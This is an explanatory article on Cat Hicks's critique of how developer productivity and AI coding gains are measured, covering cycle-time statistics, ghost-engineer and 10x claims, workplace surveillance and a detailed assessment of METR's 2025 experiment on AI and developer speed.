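# Cat Hicks's critique of AI productivity claims and developer productivity measurement

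## Who Cat Hicks is and which claims the critique answers

Cat Hicks is a psychologist who studies software developers and their teams, and a persistent critic of the numbers companies use to judge developers' productivity. Hicks first criticized older measures such as lines of code, and has since turned to claims about artificial intelligence (AI). Hicks criticizes vendors who promise that AI makes programmers faster by some percentage, managers who count what developers produce with the new tools, and commentators who announced in 2025 that AI slows developers down. Hicks argues that most of the figures in circulation don't support the conclusions people draw from them, but does not argue that the tools are useless or that nobody can measure software work.

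### Career and publications

Hicks earned a doctorate in experimental psychology at the University of California, San Diego, in 2014. She then studied how people learn technical skills at Google, at a start-up whose tool helped developers navigate unfamiliar code, and at the online school Khan Academy. She founded a research consultancy, Catharsis, in 2019, and its website gives both dates. According to Mind the Product, a publication for product managers, she paid for her first open-access study of developers' motivation herself. Pluralsight, a company that sells technical training, then recruited her to lead its Developer Success Lab, a research group she ran from 2022 to 2025.

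Much of the data behind Hicks's arguments comes from that lab. For *Developer Thriving* (2024), Hicks and Lee asked 1,282 full-time developers about their working environment and found that the answers predicted how productive the developers said they were. The lab also surveyed more than 3,000 developers and managers about AI, ran a workshop experiment on the anxiety developers feel when colleagues review their code, and analysed how long software tasks take across 216 organisations. In *Psychology, Technological Innovation, and Why We Need Science* (2025), an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Hicks complained that the technology industry had "cherry picked" its psychology by taking up psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without punishment, and leaving aside research on whether organisations treat people fairly.

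Since leaving Pluralsight, Hicks has worked through Catharsis and written a newsletter, *Fight for the Human*. Its post of 12 February 2026, "How Not to Measure the ROI from AI in your Software Organization", is for people whose employers have told them to quantify the return from AI. In July 2026 CRC Press published Hicks's *The Psychology of Software Teams*, a book of about 200 pages in which she argues against what she calls the "brains in jars" picture of developers as isolated, interchangeable computing units.

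### The records that software work leaves

Programming leaves unusually full records. Work normally starts with a ticket, an entry in a tracking program such as Jira that describes a fault to fix or a feature to build. The developer saves code in batches called commits, each labeled with an author's name and a time. When the change is ready, the developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before someone merges it into the shared code. Then somebody closes the ticket. AI assistants add a count of tokens, the fragments of text they read and write, because tokens cost money.

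Turning this trail into metrics takes little more than arithmetic. *No Silver Bullets* (Flournoy, Lee and Wu, 2025), a study from the Pluralsight lab that Hicks lists among her own, uses the common ones. Cycle time is the time from the start of a ticket to its completion, and "coding days" are the days in a week on which a developer made at least one commit. The number of pull requests merged in a month stands for how finely the developer divides up the work, and the number of comments on each pull request stands for collaboration. Each metric can be computed from a database and is a proxy for something a manager wants to know.

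Managers have understandable reasons to use counts as a measure of productivity. Software has no standard unit of output, since two tickets are rarely the same size even for the same person, and counts are concrete, inexpensive and already available. Flournoy and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers whose teams used metrics generally found them helpful but worried about what managers might do with them.

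AI has raised the pressure because companies have to pay for it. One engineering leader quoted in James Shore's *Are You Getting Your Money’s Worth from AI?* had team members each using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens on a $200 subscription, a discount that Shore expects to end at some point. Shore also observes that costs are much easier to measure than impact. Companies that still want an impact figure can use the calculator on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. The page was last updated in April 2026. The report that accompanies the calculator is partly meant for leaders "looking to defend your budget for the next fiscal year".

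### Production, productivity and performance

Much of the confusion comes from people using "productivity" to mean several different things. Hicks's group distinguishes between them. Production is the quantity of output, regardless of the resources used. Productivity is output relative to those resources. Performance is the quality, adaptability and sustainability of output over time.

Suppose a team of four closes 40 tickets in March, and in April the company doubles the team to eight and it closes 60. Production has risen by half, but productivity has fallen by a quarter, from 10 tickets per developer to 7.5. The new developers spent much of April writing automatic tests and fixing old faults. By summer, performance has improved: customers report fewer failures, and a change that used to take a week takes a day. A manager who looked only at tickets per developer in April would see the fall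 and might conclude that the new hires were a mistake.

Ticket and pull-request counts measure production, and can be turned into a rough productivity ratio. They can't measure performance, because that depends on what happens to the code afterwards. Flournoy and colleagues point out that a team may get faster because it has improved its process or because it has stopped checking its work, and a speed metric moves the same way in both cases.

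### Percentage speedups and activity dashboards

One target of the critique is the percentage speedup. A much-quoted example comes from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells the coding assistant Copilot. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (February 2023), Sida Peng and colleagues from Microsoft, GitHub and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 95 programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript, and gave some of them Copilot. Those who had it finished in 55.8% less time. The times were comparable because everyone had the same task, but that task was unlike most paid programming, where developers change large bodies of existing code that other people must maintain. The result is about productivity on one short job and doesn't by itself support a forecast for a company's whole engineering department.

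The critique also targets dashboards that use activity records to judge the people who produced them. On 5 February 2025 the software company Appfire (2025) announced that it had bought Flow, a product that collects data from Jira, GitHub and similar systems. Appfire said executives could use Flow to turn that data into "standardized developer productivity metrics" and compare them with industry benchmarks. Flow's records include data on individuals, and the extract that Flournoy and colleagues analysed held monthly figures for 11,398 people.

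Flournoy and colleagues directly criticized an unpublished study by Obstbaum and Denisov-Blanch, which concluded that nearly 10% of engineers contribute almost no work. The study relied on a machine-learning model trained on experts' ratings of just 70 commits. Flournoy and colleagues objected that outsiders could not inspect the model as they could a simple count, and that developers had no chance to describe their own work, as they would in a survey. A model that rates commits also misses work that produces none, such as helping a colleague or talking a customer out of a bad idea. Some of the 10% may well have been idle, but the method is poorly suited to distinguishing them from people whose work produced no code.

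Hicks has been equally critical of negative findings about AI. She disputed the headline finding of Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), who reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI tools had slowed down 16 experienced programmers. METR (2026), the evaluation group that ran the experiment, has since said that its follow-up gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

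### Hicks's position in outline

Hicks attributes these failures more to theory than to data. In a talk at CTO Craft Con, a conference for technology executives, she illustrated this with the electrification of rural America, as Biberovic recounts in *Tokens and PR velocity won’t tell you if your AI investment is paying off*. Large power companies would run a single wire through a district, sometimes only to a light in a shed, to claim the territory and keep rural co-operatives from building a proper network. Such wires are usually called "spite lines", though Biberovic writes "spike lines". Officials who counted lines recorded progress where the companies were blocking it. Hicks told the audience that engineering organisations are now building similar lines, mostly without knowing it.

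The story shows that an accurate count can mislead when nobody has asked what the thing counted is supposed to achieve, though it proves nothing about pull requests. Hicks advises answering that question before choosing measures. For AI, she would start with developers' working conditions, and above all with whether they believe their employer treats learning as legitimate work, rather than with token consumption or the pace of pull requests.

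Hicks attributes a developer's results mostly to their environment and only in small part to fixed personal traits, so she thinks ranking individuals answers the wrong question. She also thinks pressure to look productive is itself harmful. In ShiftMag's *Dr. Cat Hicks on Why Developers Feel Anxious At Work*, which reports an earlier talk, she warns that teams fixated on showing short-term results become less able to protect what their long-term results depend on. She describes engineers who rush to meet a deadline and later have to fix the same bugs again.

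Hicks does not oppose AI tools. Catharsis advises companies that are adopting them, and its website describes AI as a possible "cognitive scaffold" for harder and better work. Hicks also publishes a free add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. After a developer finishes substantial design work, the add-on offers an optional 10-to-15-minute exercise based on the project, such as predicting how a piece of code will behave or recalling an earlier decision. It addresses the worry that people will stop learning. Hicks warns on the Catharsis website that juniors who never learn to debug, because AI did it for them, will be the mid-level engineers in three years. She gives no figures for this forecast.

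She does not reject metrics either. The same site calls software metrics "a tremendous opportunity" to evaluate AI adoption, provided that someone with the right training analyses them.

### Commercial interests

Hicks has had money at stake on more than one side of this argument. Pluralsight owned Flow, a dashboard product, throughout her time there and sold it to Appfire in 2025. Larridin, a competing vendor, says Pluralsight paid $170 million for the product in 2019, when it was called GitPrime. Hicks's lab was closely tied to the commercial business. In a podcast transcript on Pluralsight's website, she names Flow as the place "where I work", and on the Catharsis site she credits her Pluralsight years with more than $10 million in "research-driven sales and renewal value".

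The lab's publications helped make the case for measurement. Pluralsight's white paper *Developer Thriving* reported that 87% of developers believed in the benefits of using metrics to measure their work, but only 20–30% were on teams that consistently used team-level metrics. It promised recommendations on using "the right software metrics the right way" and stated that increased measurement "leads to" a greater sense of value and mastery among developers. The questionnaires, interviews and focus groups it describes as sources can hardly support this causal claim. Hicks now criticizes other people's productivity claims for the same kind of overreach.

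Even so, Hicks was already making this criticism while Pluralsight employed her. In the abstract of a 2023 conference talk, *Where we're going wrong with developer productivity*, she called attempts to measure developer productivity potentially "risky, damaging, and downright misleading". A company that sells dashboards can accept that message if the remedy is a better dashboard. *No Silver Bullets* is much more sceptical about a metric of the kind Flow supplied, and is dated March 2025, a month after Pluralsight sold the product. An analysis of that size takes far longer than a month, so the timing is weak evidence either way. The study did depend on Flow for its data, though, and the 216 organisations had opted in rather than the individual developers.

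Hicks now has a financial incentive to reach a different conclusion, that learning culture matters more than pull requests, because companies persuaded of this are likely customers for Hicks's consultancy, Catharsis. It sells audits of how a company measures its work, which typically last three to four weeks, and six-to-ten-week projects to design changes in how its engineers work and learn. Hicks also charges for talks. The consultancy's home page leads with a percentage of its own. Hicks reports there, from a survey of 3,267 developers, that teams which put effort into learning together were 25–30% more effective while they adopted AI. Biberovic's account of the CTO Craft Con talk describes the link between learning culture and effectiveness as a correlation. Elsewhere on the site Hicks makes a much stronger claim, calling it a "gain" that comes with improving learning culture alone.

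Hicks (2026) notes in *Updates from the Psychology of Software Teams!* that all her studies are available as open-access preprints and that any organisation can use the questionnaires for free. A company that doubts the 25–30% figure can therefore run the same questions on its own teams without paying Catharsis.

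## Why time and output counts say little about a developer

The main evidence behind Hicks's objection to ranking developers is *No Silver Bullets*, a March 2025 preprint on cycle time from her lab at Pluralsight. Hicks is the fourth author, after John Flournoy, Carol Lee and Maggie Wu, and she helped conceive the project, secured its funding and supervised the work. Flournoy and colleagues studied which working conditions go with shorter cycle times, and how much cycle time varies between developers and from month to month for the same developer. The monthly variation matters most for the critique, because if one person's figures swing widely without any change in ability, a manager who looks at a month or a quarter is mostly seeing noise.

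### How the study separated people from months

The data come from 2022 and contain 55,619 monthly observations of 11,398 people, fewer than five months per person on average. For each developer and month, the researchers calculated the median time to close the tickets opened that month. They also adjusted for the share of tickets still open when data collection ended in March 2023.

Cycle times can't be negative, and most are fairly short while a few are extremely long, so a bell curve fits them badly. Flournoy and colleagues used a Weibull distribution, which statisticians often use to model the time until something happens. It is defined by two numbers, a scale that stretches or shrinks all the times together and a shape that determines whether a ticket becomes more or less likely to close the longer it stays open. The model is also hierarchical, with a baseline for each organization and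 one for each developer within it, and both can change over the year. This keeps developers from looking slow just because their company opens tickets months before work starts rather than on the same day.

For each working condition, the researchers then calculated each developer's average for the year and how far each month departed from that average. The yearly averages show between-person effects, and the monthly departures show within-person effects. The two effects can be opposite, as the paper illustrates with typing. People make more mistakes when they type faster than usual, but fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, perhaps because they have had more practice.

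Developers whose tickets included a larger share of defects over the year had longer cycle times, but in months when a developer's own share rose, their cycle time fell. The table converts the published coefficients into percentages.

| Change | Cycle time, same developer in a different month | Cycle time, developers compared over the year |
|---|---|---|
| One more coding day a week | 7.6% shorter | 8.0% shorter |
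| One more merged pull request a month | 1.3% shorter | 0.8% shorter |
| Defect share of tickets up 10 percentage points | 1.9% shorter | 6.2% longer |
| One more comment per pull request | 0.5% longer | 1.0% longer |

Flournoy and colleagues suggest that developers who spend the whole year on bugs may get the hardest ones, or may be juniors who take longer over everything. A month with unusually many bugs may be one of small repairs instead of a large feature. These explanations are guesses, since the data did not include the content of the tickets. A manager who saw that the bug fixers were slower than other developers might take bugs away from them to speed them up, even though a given developer tended to be faster in months with more bugs.

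The results for collaboration were also mixed. Developers who contributed to pull requests with more of their colleagues had shorter cycle times, but those whose pull requests drew more comments had longer ones. Both are measures of collaboration, so a dashboard using only one could make teamwork look helpful or harmful, depending on which one it used.

### What one month's figure is worth

These effects are small beside the ordinary variation, as a calculation from the published estimates shows. In a Weibull distribution with scale λ and shape k, a fraction p of the values lie below λ × (−ln(1 − p))^(1/k). For a typical developer in a typical organization, the estimated scale is exp(14.3484) seconds, or about 20 days, and the shape is exp(0.1214), or about 1.13. Setting p to 0.1 and 0.9 gives 2.7 days and 41 days. The middle 80% of that developer's monthly values therefore range from about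 3 days to about 6 weeks, a 15-fold difference, with a median of about two weeks.

Now suppose the same developer gains an extra coding day every week, which is a large change. The coefficient of −0.0794 shortens cycle time by about 8%, so the range becomes roughly 2.5 to 38 days and the median falls by about one day. The paper puts the gain at roughly 2 days, against a raw median of 13, probably because it uses expected cycle times, which the few very slow months pull upwards. Either gain is too small to see by watching one person for a month. Flournoy and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simulating ten developers' cycle times with few, average and many coding days. The three sets of predictions overlapped almost completely.

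They also warn against dismissing small effects, because a day or two saved on the typical ticket adds up across an organization. However, these figures are all associations, because the study did not experimentally change how many days anyone coded.

### Ranking developers

Developers do still differ from one another. After the model adjusts for organization and measured working conditions, lasting differences between individuals have a standard deviation of 0.65 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.47 between organizations. A developer one standard deviation slower than average therefore has cycle times about 1.9 times as long, month after month, which is a much bigger difference than an extra coding day makes.

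By the same model, this slower developer would still post a shorter cycle time than an average colleague in about one month out of three. Lasting differences between people account for only about a quarter of the variation in one month's figures within an organization. A bonus or warning based on a single month's figures would therefore depend more on chance than on the person.

Averaging over more months reduces the noise. If months are independent, lasting differences between developers account for about four-fifths of the variation in twelve-month averages. They probably aren't independent, since a difficult project can slow someone down for half a year, so four-fifths is likely too high. Even so, noise is a strong argument against monthly and quarterly rankings but a much weaker one against annual rankings.

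In Aviator's *Measuring Cycle Time with Dr. Cat Hicks* (2025), Hicks advises companies to collect a year of data before deciding that any figure is unusual. One reason she gives is that the study found "clear seasonality patterns". This overstates the paper's findings, which were a slight fall in cycle time over the year and a very small fall towards the end of each quarter, the latter with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. The month-to-month noise is a better reason for her advice.

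Averaging over a year leaves a reliable difference in cycle time between developers, but a manager still has to find out what causes it. Some developers get harder tickets. Others wait longer for answers from another department, or spend their afternoons helping colleagues. Senior engineers told Hicks that they unblock other people and that "none of that shows up in my own metrics". In earlier research by her group, more than 60% of developers without management duties said they worked closely with others who had a different manager, so the person doing the ranking may miss much of this help. Tickets can also credit one developer with work that two did together. These problems are the basis of the case against annual rankings, because more data of the same kind can't explain why cycle times differ.

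The sample was also limited to organizations that were customers of Flow, and the researchers could not check how promptly anyone closed a ticket. Late closing would add noise unrelated to how fast people work. Companies that are stricter about closing tickets might have steadier figures.

### Before-and-after comparisons of AI tools

The same noise makes it hard for companies to tell whether an AI assistant has made their developers faster. If a tool cut cycle time by 20%, then under the 2022 estimates a developer's first month with it would look faster than the month before about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a tool that had no effect. A manager who tries the assistant on one team and compares two months will learn almost nothing, and enthusiasts and sceptics could each find a developer whose numbers appear to support their view.

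The improvement is much easier to detect in larger groups. With 100 developers and a month of data before and after, a 20% improvement would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, which is easy to miss. With 1,000 developers, it would be more than four times its standard error. But averaging over more developers reduces only random variation. If the company also hired people, changed its ticketing rules or finished a big project in the same period, the measured change will include those effects as well as the tool's.

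*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) handled both problems with a design close to the one Hicks's group recommends. It followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months and compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they began using AI. It estimated the background trend from colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to double the earlier level after roughly nine months.

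Before they used the AI tools, the company's early adopters were already producing more pull requests than everyone else, by nearly two standard deviations. A simple comparison of AI users with non-users would have counted that gap as a benefit of AI. He and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring changes within each person, but developers still chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain. The study also counted pull requests, which doesn't show how much the extra code was worth. Still, it shows that activity data can detect an effect of AI in a large group over a long period, even where they reveal little about one developer in one month.

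It also shows how much programming has changed since 2022. At this company, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The Pluralsight data predate agents that write whole pull requests, so the 8% estimate may no longer hold, and the spread of cycle times may have changed. The reasons for separating differences between developers from variation between months do not depend on whether a person or an agent writes the code.

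### The "10x engineer"

Hicks's group uses the cycle time results to argue against a popular belief that a small number of programmers consistently outperform the others tenfold. Flournoy and colleagues trace the idea to a 1968 study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant that timed programmers on small laboratory tasks. Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* then helped make it widely accepted. Hicks also traced the idea to the 1968 study, a little tentatively, in a conversation hosted by the data-science company Posit (2025).

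The paper objects that the supposed law generalizes from twelve people and treats time spent on a task as a measure of both effort and cost. Larger studies of similar tasks failed to reproduce it. The claim also ignores how much the same programmer varies from one task to the next, so part of the gap between the fastest and the slowest may come from comparing one programmer's good day with another's bad day. The 1968 researchers were, if anything, more worried about slow programmers, and wrote that one poor performer could use up as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones.

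These are good reasons to distrust the number, but they don't show that large differences are a myth. The group's own model allows a rough check. If lasting differences follow the bell curve that the model assumes, about one developer in 5,600 would have cycle times a tenth of the average, which is too rare for a company to base its hiring on. On the same assumption, however, a developer at the slow 95th percentile would have cycle times about eight times as long as one at the fast 5th percentile. Big, persistent gaps in cycle time are therefore quite ordinary, but believers in 10x engineers lack evidence that these gaps reflect talent and not the assignment of work.

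Hicks's group also thinks the belief that success comes from innate brilliance may do harm. The group's earlier research suggests that developers who hold this belief may be more prone to anxiety when their tools and roles change quickly.

### The "ghost engineer"

Yegor Denisov-Blanch, one of the Stanford researchers behind the "ghost engineer" claim, wrote on Twitter in late 2024 that 9.5% of engineers do almost no work, citing data from more than 50,000 engineers at hundreds of companies. 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?* defines a ghost engineer as anyone whose measured performance was less than a tenth of the median engineer's. The critical blog yieldcode.blog reports, from a presentation of the same research, that the share was 6% among office workers and 14% among fully remote ones.

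The underlying model estimates how much work went into a commit. *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2024) reported that its estimates correlated with experts' judgments at 0.82 for coding time and 0.86 for implementation time. Hicks's group criticized the model for being opaque and for being trained on only 70 commits. The correlations partly answer that criticism, since they suggest the model can approximate experts' judgments on the kind of code they rated.

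The model's accuracy doesn't validate a judgment about a person, because that judgment also assumes that an engineer's work ends up in commits. In the figures yieldcode.blog reproduces, about 58% of the ghosts made fewer than three commits a month, so a plain count would have flagged most of the group without machine learning. The other 42% made trivial changes such as deleting a line.

Denisov-Blanch had answered the objection about work outside commits before *No Silver Bullets* appeared. He told 404 Media that he believed the algorithm controlled for such work because his team excluded employees whom companies had identified as doing more than writing code. When the algorithm flagged someone else, the company looked into it. Sometimes the company reported that "they're fine", and the researchers excluded that person too. At other times it was very surprised. The procedure is sensible,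 but these exclusions show that the algorithm flags some people who are doing their jobs. Without knowing how many flagged engineers the companies checked and how many they cleared, nobody can say how much of the 9.5% is error.

His group has elsewhere advised caution about using language models' code reviews for real decisions. Stanford's *Software Engineering Productivity Research* page, which invites companies to connect their repositories, lists a separate experiment in which four language models assessed 70 Java commits five times each. The answers varied even under settings meant to keep them constant. Denisov-Blanch was less careful in his tweets about ghost engineers, where he wrote that companies could lay off tens of thousands of engineers and save billions of dollars.

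Like Hicks, Denisov-Blanch has a commercial interest. AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Yegor Denisov-Blanch*, says he co-founded P10Y to commercialize related measurement techniques. The profile describes the 9.5% figure as "specific to his methodology and sample", a much narrower claim than the one that spread on Twitter.

### Surveillance, fairness and candour

Tracking individuals is also common outside software. In 2022, a *New York Times* investigation that Scientific American cites found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity. Hicks objects to such tracking partly on moral grounds and partly because people who feel watched change what they reveal, which leaves the employer knowing less.

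Flournoy and colleagues base their argument mostly on research about workplaces in general. On trust, they cite Kirstie Ball's 2010 overview of workplace surveillance and two 2024 studies, by Grisold and colleagues and by Mettler, on the discontent that monitoring can cause. They also cite work by Caesens, Lagios and their colleagues that links employees' sense of being treated as a mere tool by their organization to lower well-being and worse results at work. On fairness, they cite Joel Brockner's finding that people who already consider their employer unjust experience its decisions and evaluations differently, and a 2018 study by Quadlin as evidence that evaluators may apply metrics differently depending on a person's visible identity.

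The statistical results make the fairness problem worse. If an average developer ranks below a slower colleague in a third of months, monthly rankings will regularly penalize people for nothing they did. Those people can't appeal effectively either, because the number is accurate.

Hicks's claims about candour come mainly from what developers have told her. In the talk reported by ShiftMag, she said that people judged by tickets closed stop experimenting and asking questions, and hide what they don't know in case it counts against them. She said some also hoard knowledge to stay ahead of their colleagues. In the Posit conversation, she described managers who try to control people as "in the land of being a surveillance asshole". She also said that good news travels through organizations much faster than bad news, because anyone who reports a problem has to weigh the risk of doing so.

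This is plausible, but the cycle time study can't confirm it, because it includes no survey answers from the developers whose records it analysed and doesn't compare monitored teams with unmonitored ones. In the group's own surveys, developers on teams with metrics generally considered them useful, so measurement alone doesn't seem to destroy trust. How managers use the numbers probably matters more. Denisov-Blanch partly agrees. He told 404 Media that tracking keystrokes creates "a low trust environment and a toxic culture" and that he was trying not to do surveillance. He also imagined a future in which companies pay and dismiss engineers based on their results, as they do salespeople, and said privacy agreements prevented him from commenting on whether his research had informed any layoffs. Engineers at risk of dismissal may find a score based on commits just as intrusive as keystroke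 tracking.

ShiftMag reports a survey in which almost 90% of engineering managers believed they made developers' work visible to the company, but only 24% of developers agreed. Abandoning measurement would not make that work any more visible. Hicks told Aviator that thoughtful measurement could help if it supports learning and nobody turns it into a leaderboard. For example, she can imagine a developer tracking their own cycle time, without a manager involved, and noticing that meetings or poor sleep are slowing them down.

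## How Hicks read the METR experiment on AI and coding speed

In July 2025, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to do their work when they could use AI. Hicks published a long critique of its methods the same month. She thought the result was too weak to support the claims people were basing on it. Most of her objections concern what the measured slowdown means, and only a few suggest that the measurement itself could be wrong.

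### The experiment

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could choose to use any AI tools or had to work without generative AI.

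The developers finished 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their own working time, which included making any changes after a colleague's review but not waiting for the review.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

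The 19% comes from a regression, log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε. T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time with AI is exp(β) − 1. Including F adjusts for task difficulty. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so AI could not have influenced them. Before this adjustment, the average times differed by 34%, but the AI tasks also happened to be a little harder, with forecasts averaging 116 minutes against 106.

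Earlier trials had mostly found that AI saved time. In *How much does AI impact development speed*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. METR gave up the convenience of a shared task to observe developers doing ordinary work on code they knew. Hicks most admired this and the difficult recruiting, and thought the press had given them the least credit. She also praised METR for publishing the instructions it gave participants. Sean Goedecke, an engineer who often complains about AI research, was more enthusiastic. His *METR's AI productivity study is really good* commended the study for testing up-to-date tools when many others still used older models.

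### Time and productivity

Becker and colleagues wrote that they set out to "directly measure" AI's effect on productivity. Hicks objected to "directly" because a developer can save time by doing poor work whose problems appear much later. She remarked that a slowdown might be good news if that is how people use AI.

The objection is weaker here than against ticket counts. Developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, and their code went through the project's usual review. Output was therefore roughly fixed, and doing the same work in less time is higher productivity by the definition Hicks's own group uses. There was also little evidence that quality differed. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

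Output was only roughly fixed, though. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work. That could also be chance (p = 0.16), and the extra lines could be useful tests or padding. The experiment also left out reviewers' time, which can be substantial, so it would miss any extra review work that AI caused. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed records from 718 firms and found that coding agents, AI tools that carry out whole tasks, raised coding productivity. But reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully reach the firms' output.

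Completion time also doesn't measure effort. Some of METR's participants said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have been willing to work somewhat more slowly if the work took less effort.

### How freely the developers worked

Hicks also pointed out that METR didn't control how developers used AI. One might ask ChatGPT a question, another might let Cursor edit several files, and a third might not use AI at all. In the screen recordings that METR labeled, developers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of permission to use AI. The result can help a company decide whether to buy licenses, but it doesn't show which tool or habit slowed developers down.

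Developers sometimes didn't use AI when they were allowed to, but this can't explain the slowdown. If permission alone has no effect, those tasks pull the average slowdown toward zero, and the slowdown on the remaining tasks would be about 23%. Overuse is a more serious possibility. Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI where it didn't help. The estimated slowdown was larger among those who said they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible, but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

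The developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, and they sometimes worked on several at once. Both could bias the result. If a developer did the tasks without AI in the morning, when fresh, and left the AI tasks for late afternoon, the AI tasks could take longer even if the tool helped. Becker and colleagues described this risk themselves. No participant reported working that way, but the researchers could not rule it out.

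The other possible bias is spillover, where working under one condition changes the results under the other. A developer who uses Cursor to learn how a file works may later fix a related bug faster without AI, which would make AI look worse than it is. If AI instead leaves the developer with a poorer grasp of the code, the next task without it may take longer, which would make AI look better than it is. Randomizing the task order would prevent the first bias but not spillover.

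These are Hicks's strongest objections to the slowdown figure itself, because a larger sample would not remove either bias. The size of the biases is unknown. They would have to add about 20 minutes to a two-hour task to produce the whole slowdown. To hide the 20% time saving that developers believed in, they would have to make the AI tasks look almost 50% longer than they were, relative to the others, which is much harder to believe.

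Hicks was also troubled by how much the tasks differed, since nobody can observe the same developer solving the same problem for the first time both with AI and without it. But random assignment solves this problem by spreading hard and easy tasks across both groups by chance, so their differences balance out on average. Varied tasks, like the varied cycle times in Hicks's own research, make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

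### Whether it was a randomized controlled trial

Becker and colleagues called the study a randomized controlled trial (RCT). Ben Recht, whose critique Hicks quoted, disliked the label because all 16 people worked under both conditions. "There is no control group!" he wrote in *Are developers finally out of a job* (Recht, 2025). He also raised the spillover problem again, questioning whether the study met a standard assumption of such trials, that treating one unit doesn't affect the others. Hicks preferred to call the experiment a field study. She also disliked using medical language to make one kind of research sound more authoritative than others, though she acknowledged that informed people disagreed with her. One of them, Stephen Wild, considered "within-person RCT" a reasonable description.

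Wild's description is better. An RCT assigns units to conditions by chance, and the units can be tasks as well as people. The tasks without AI were the control group. In its paper, METR also calls this type of research a field experiment, and the two terms are compatible. But Hicks is right that readers can't learn anything about spillover from the label.

She also raised the problem that tasks by the same developer may resemble one another, in which case 246 tasks contain less information than 246 independent observations. Hicks noted that one of the authors had since replied that correcting for this made little difference. The paper's results support the reply for most methods, although one that resampled developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The main interval's lower limit is only 2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero.

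### What the developers believed

Much of the publicity came from the contrast between the measured slowdown and the developers' belief that AI had helped them. Hicks objected that developers were asked different questions before and after the work. Beforehand, they estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. Afterwards, they gave a single figure for how much AI had changed their speed over the whole study. That figure might depend heavily on the last task they remembered, and Hicks would have asked after each task instead.

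Hicks was right that 24% and 20% are not repeated measurements of the same belief, so comparing them can't show how little developers learned from experience. The measured 19% slowdown doesn't depend on either answer. The difference in wording also doesn't easily explain why people who took longer with AI believed on average that it had saved them a fifth of their time.

Hicks also suspected that the study's materials encouraged optimism. The developers' instructions called it the "METR Human Uplift Pilot" and told them they might like to know "if AI actually speeds you up". Two of her other examples were mistaken. The phrase "aims to measure speedup" appeared in material for the outside experts METR asked to predict the result, and only those experts could earn money for accurate predictions. The developers received their hourly rate however accurate their predictions were.

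Hopeful wording could have raised the developers' forecasts and later beliefs. It is a poor explanation for the slowdown, because people who expect AI to help would be more likely to underreport how long they spent on tasks when using it. METR also compared the reported times with the length of the screen recordings for the same tasks. The recordings showed a 25% slowdown, and the developers' reports showed 24%.

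Hicks drew attention to a finding most coverage overlooked, that the developers' forecasts tracked actual times about equally well with AI (a correlation of 0.64) and without it (0.59). The developers could still tell which tasks would take longer, a kind of judgment Hicks considers important for planning.

A correlation can be high even when every forecast is too low. If a developer predicts 30, 60 and 90 minutes for tasks that take 50, 100 and 150, the correlation is perfect, but every task takes two-thirds longer than predicted. METR's participants ranked their tasks fairly well and were still wrong about AI's average effect. Both findings matter because a team needs the ranking to decide what to do first and the total to promise a delivery date.

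### Which developers and which tasks

Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, and Hicks thought the study should have measured their experience better. She suggested training people to use one tool in a comparable way and testing how they approached the same problems before and after the training. METR gave each developer basic training in a 30-minute call, but checked only that they could prompt the assistant and accept or undo its edits.

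Inexperience with Cursor doesn't obviously explain the slowdown. Developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The data past 50 hours are almost useless. The one developer in that group at first seemed to take about 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their own experience and also belonged in the group. Including that developer's tasks cut the saving to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues accepted that much more practice might produce a speedup.

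Hicks also argued that the slowdown weakened in some groups of tasks. Where developers had little experience with the type of task, or needed a lot of outside documentation, the interval around the estimated effect included zero. She would rather have led with the chart showing this than with the headline average.

But those intervals would probably include zero even if AI had the same effect on every task. METR collected these ratings only for the second half of the tasks and then split those tasks into two groups, so each group had about a quarter of the data. A random quarter of the tasks, with the same 19% slowdown, would have an interval from roughly −13% to +62%. Becker and colleagues warned that the study was too small for such comparisons to be reliable.

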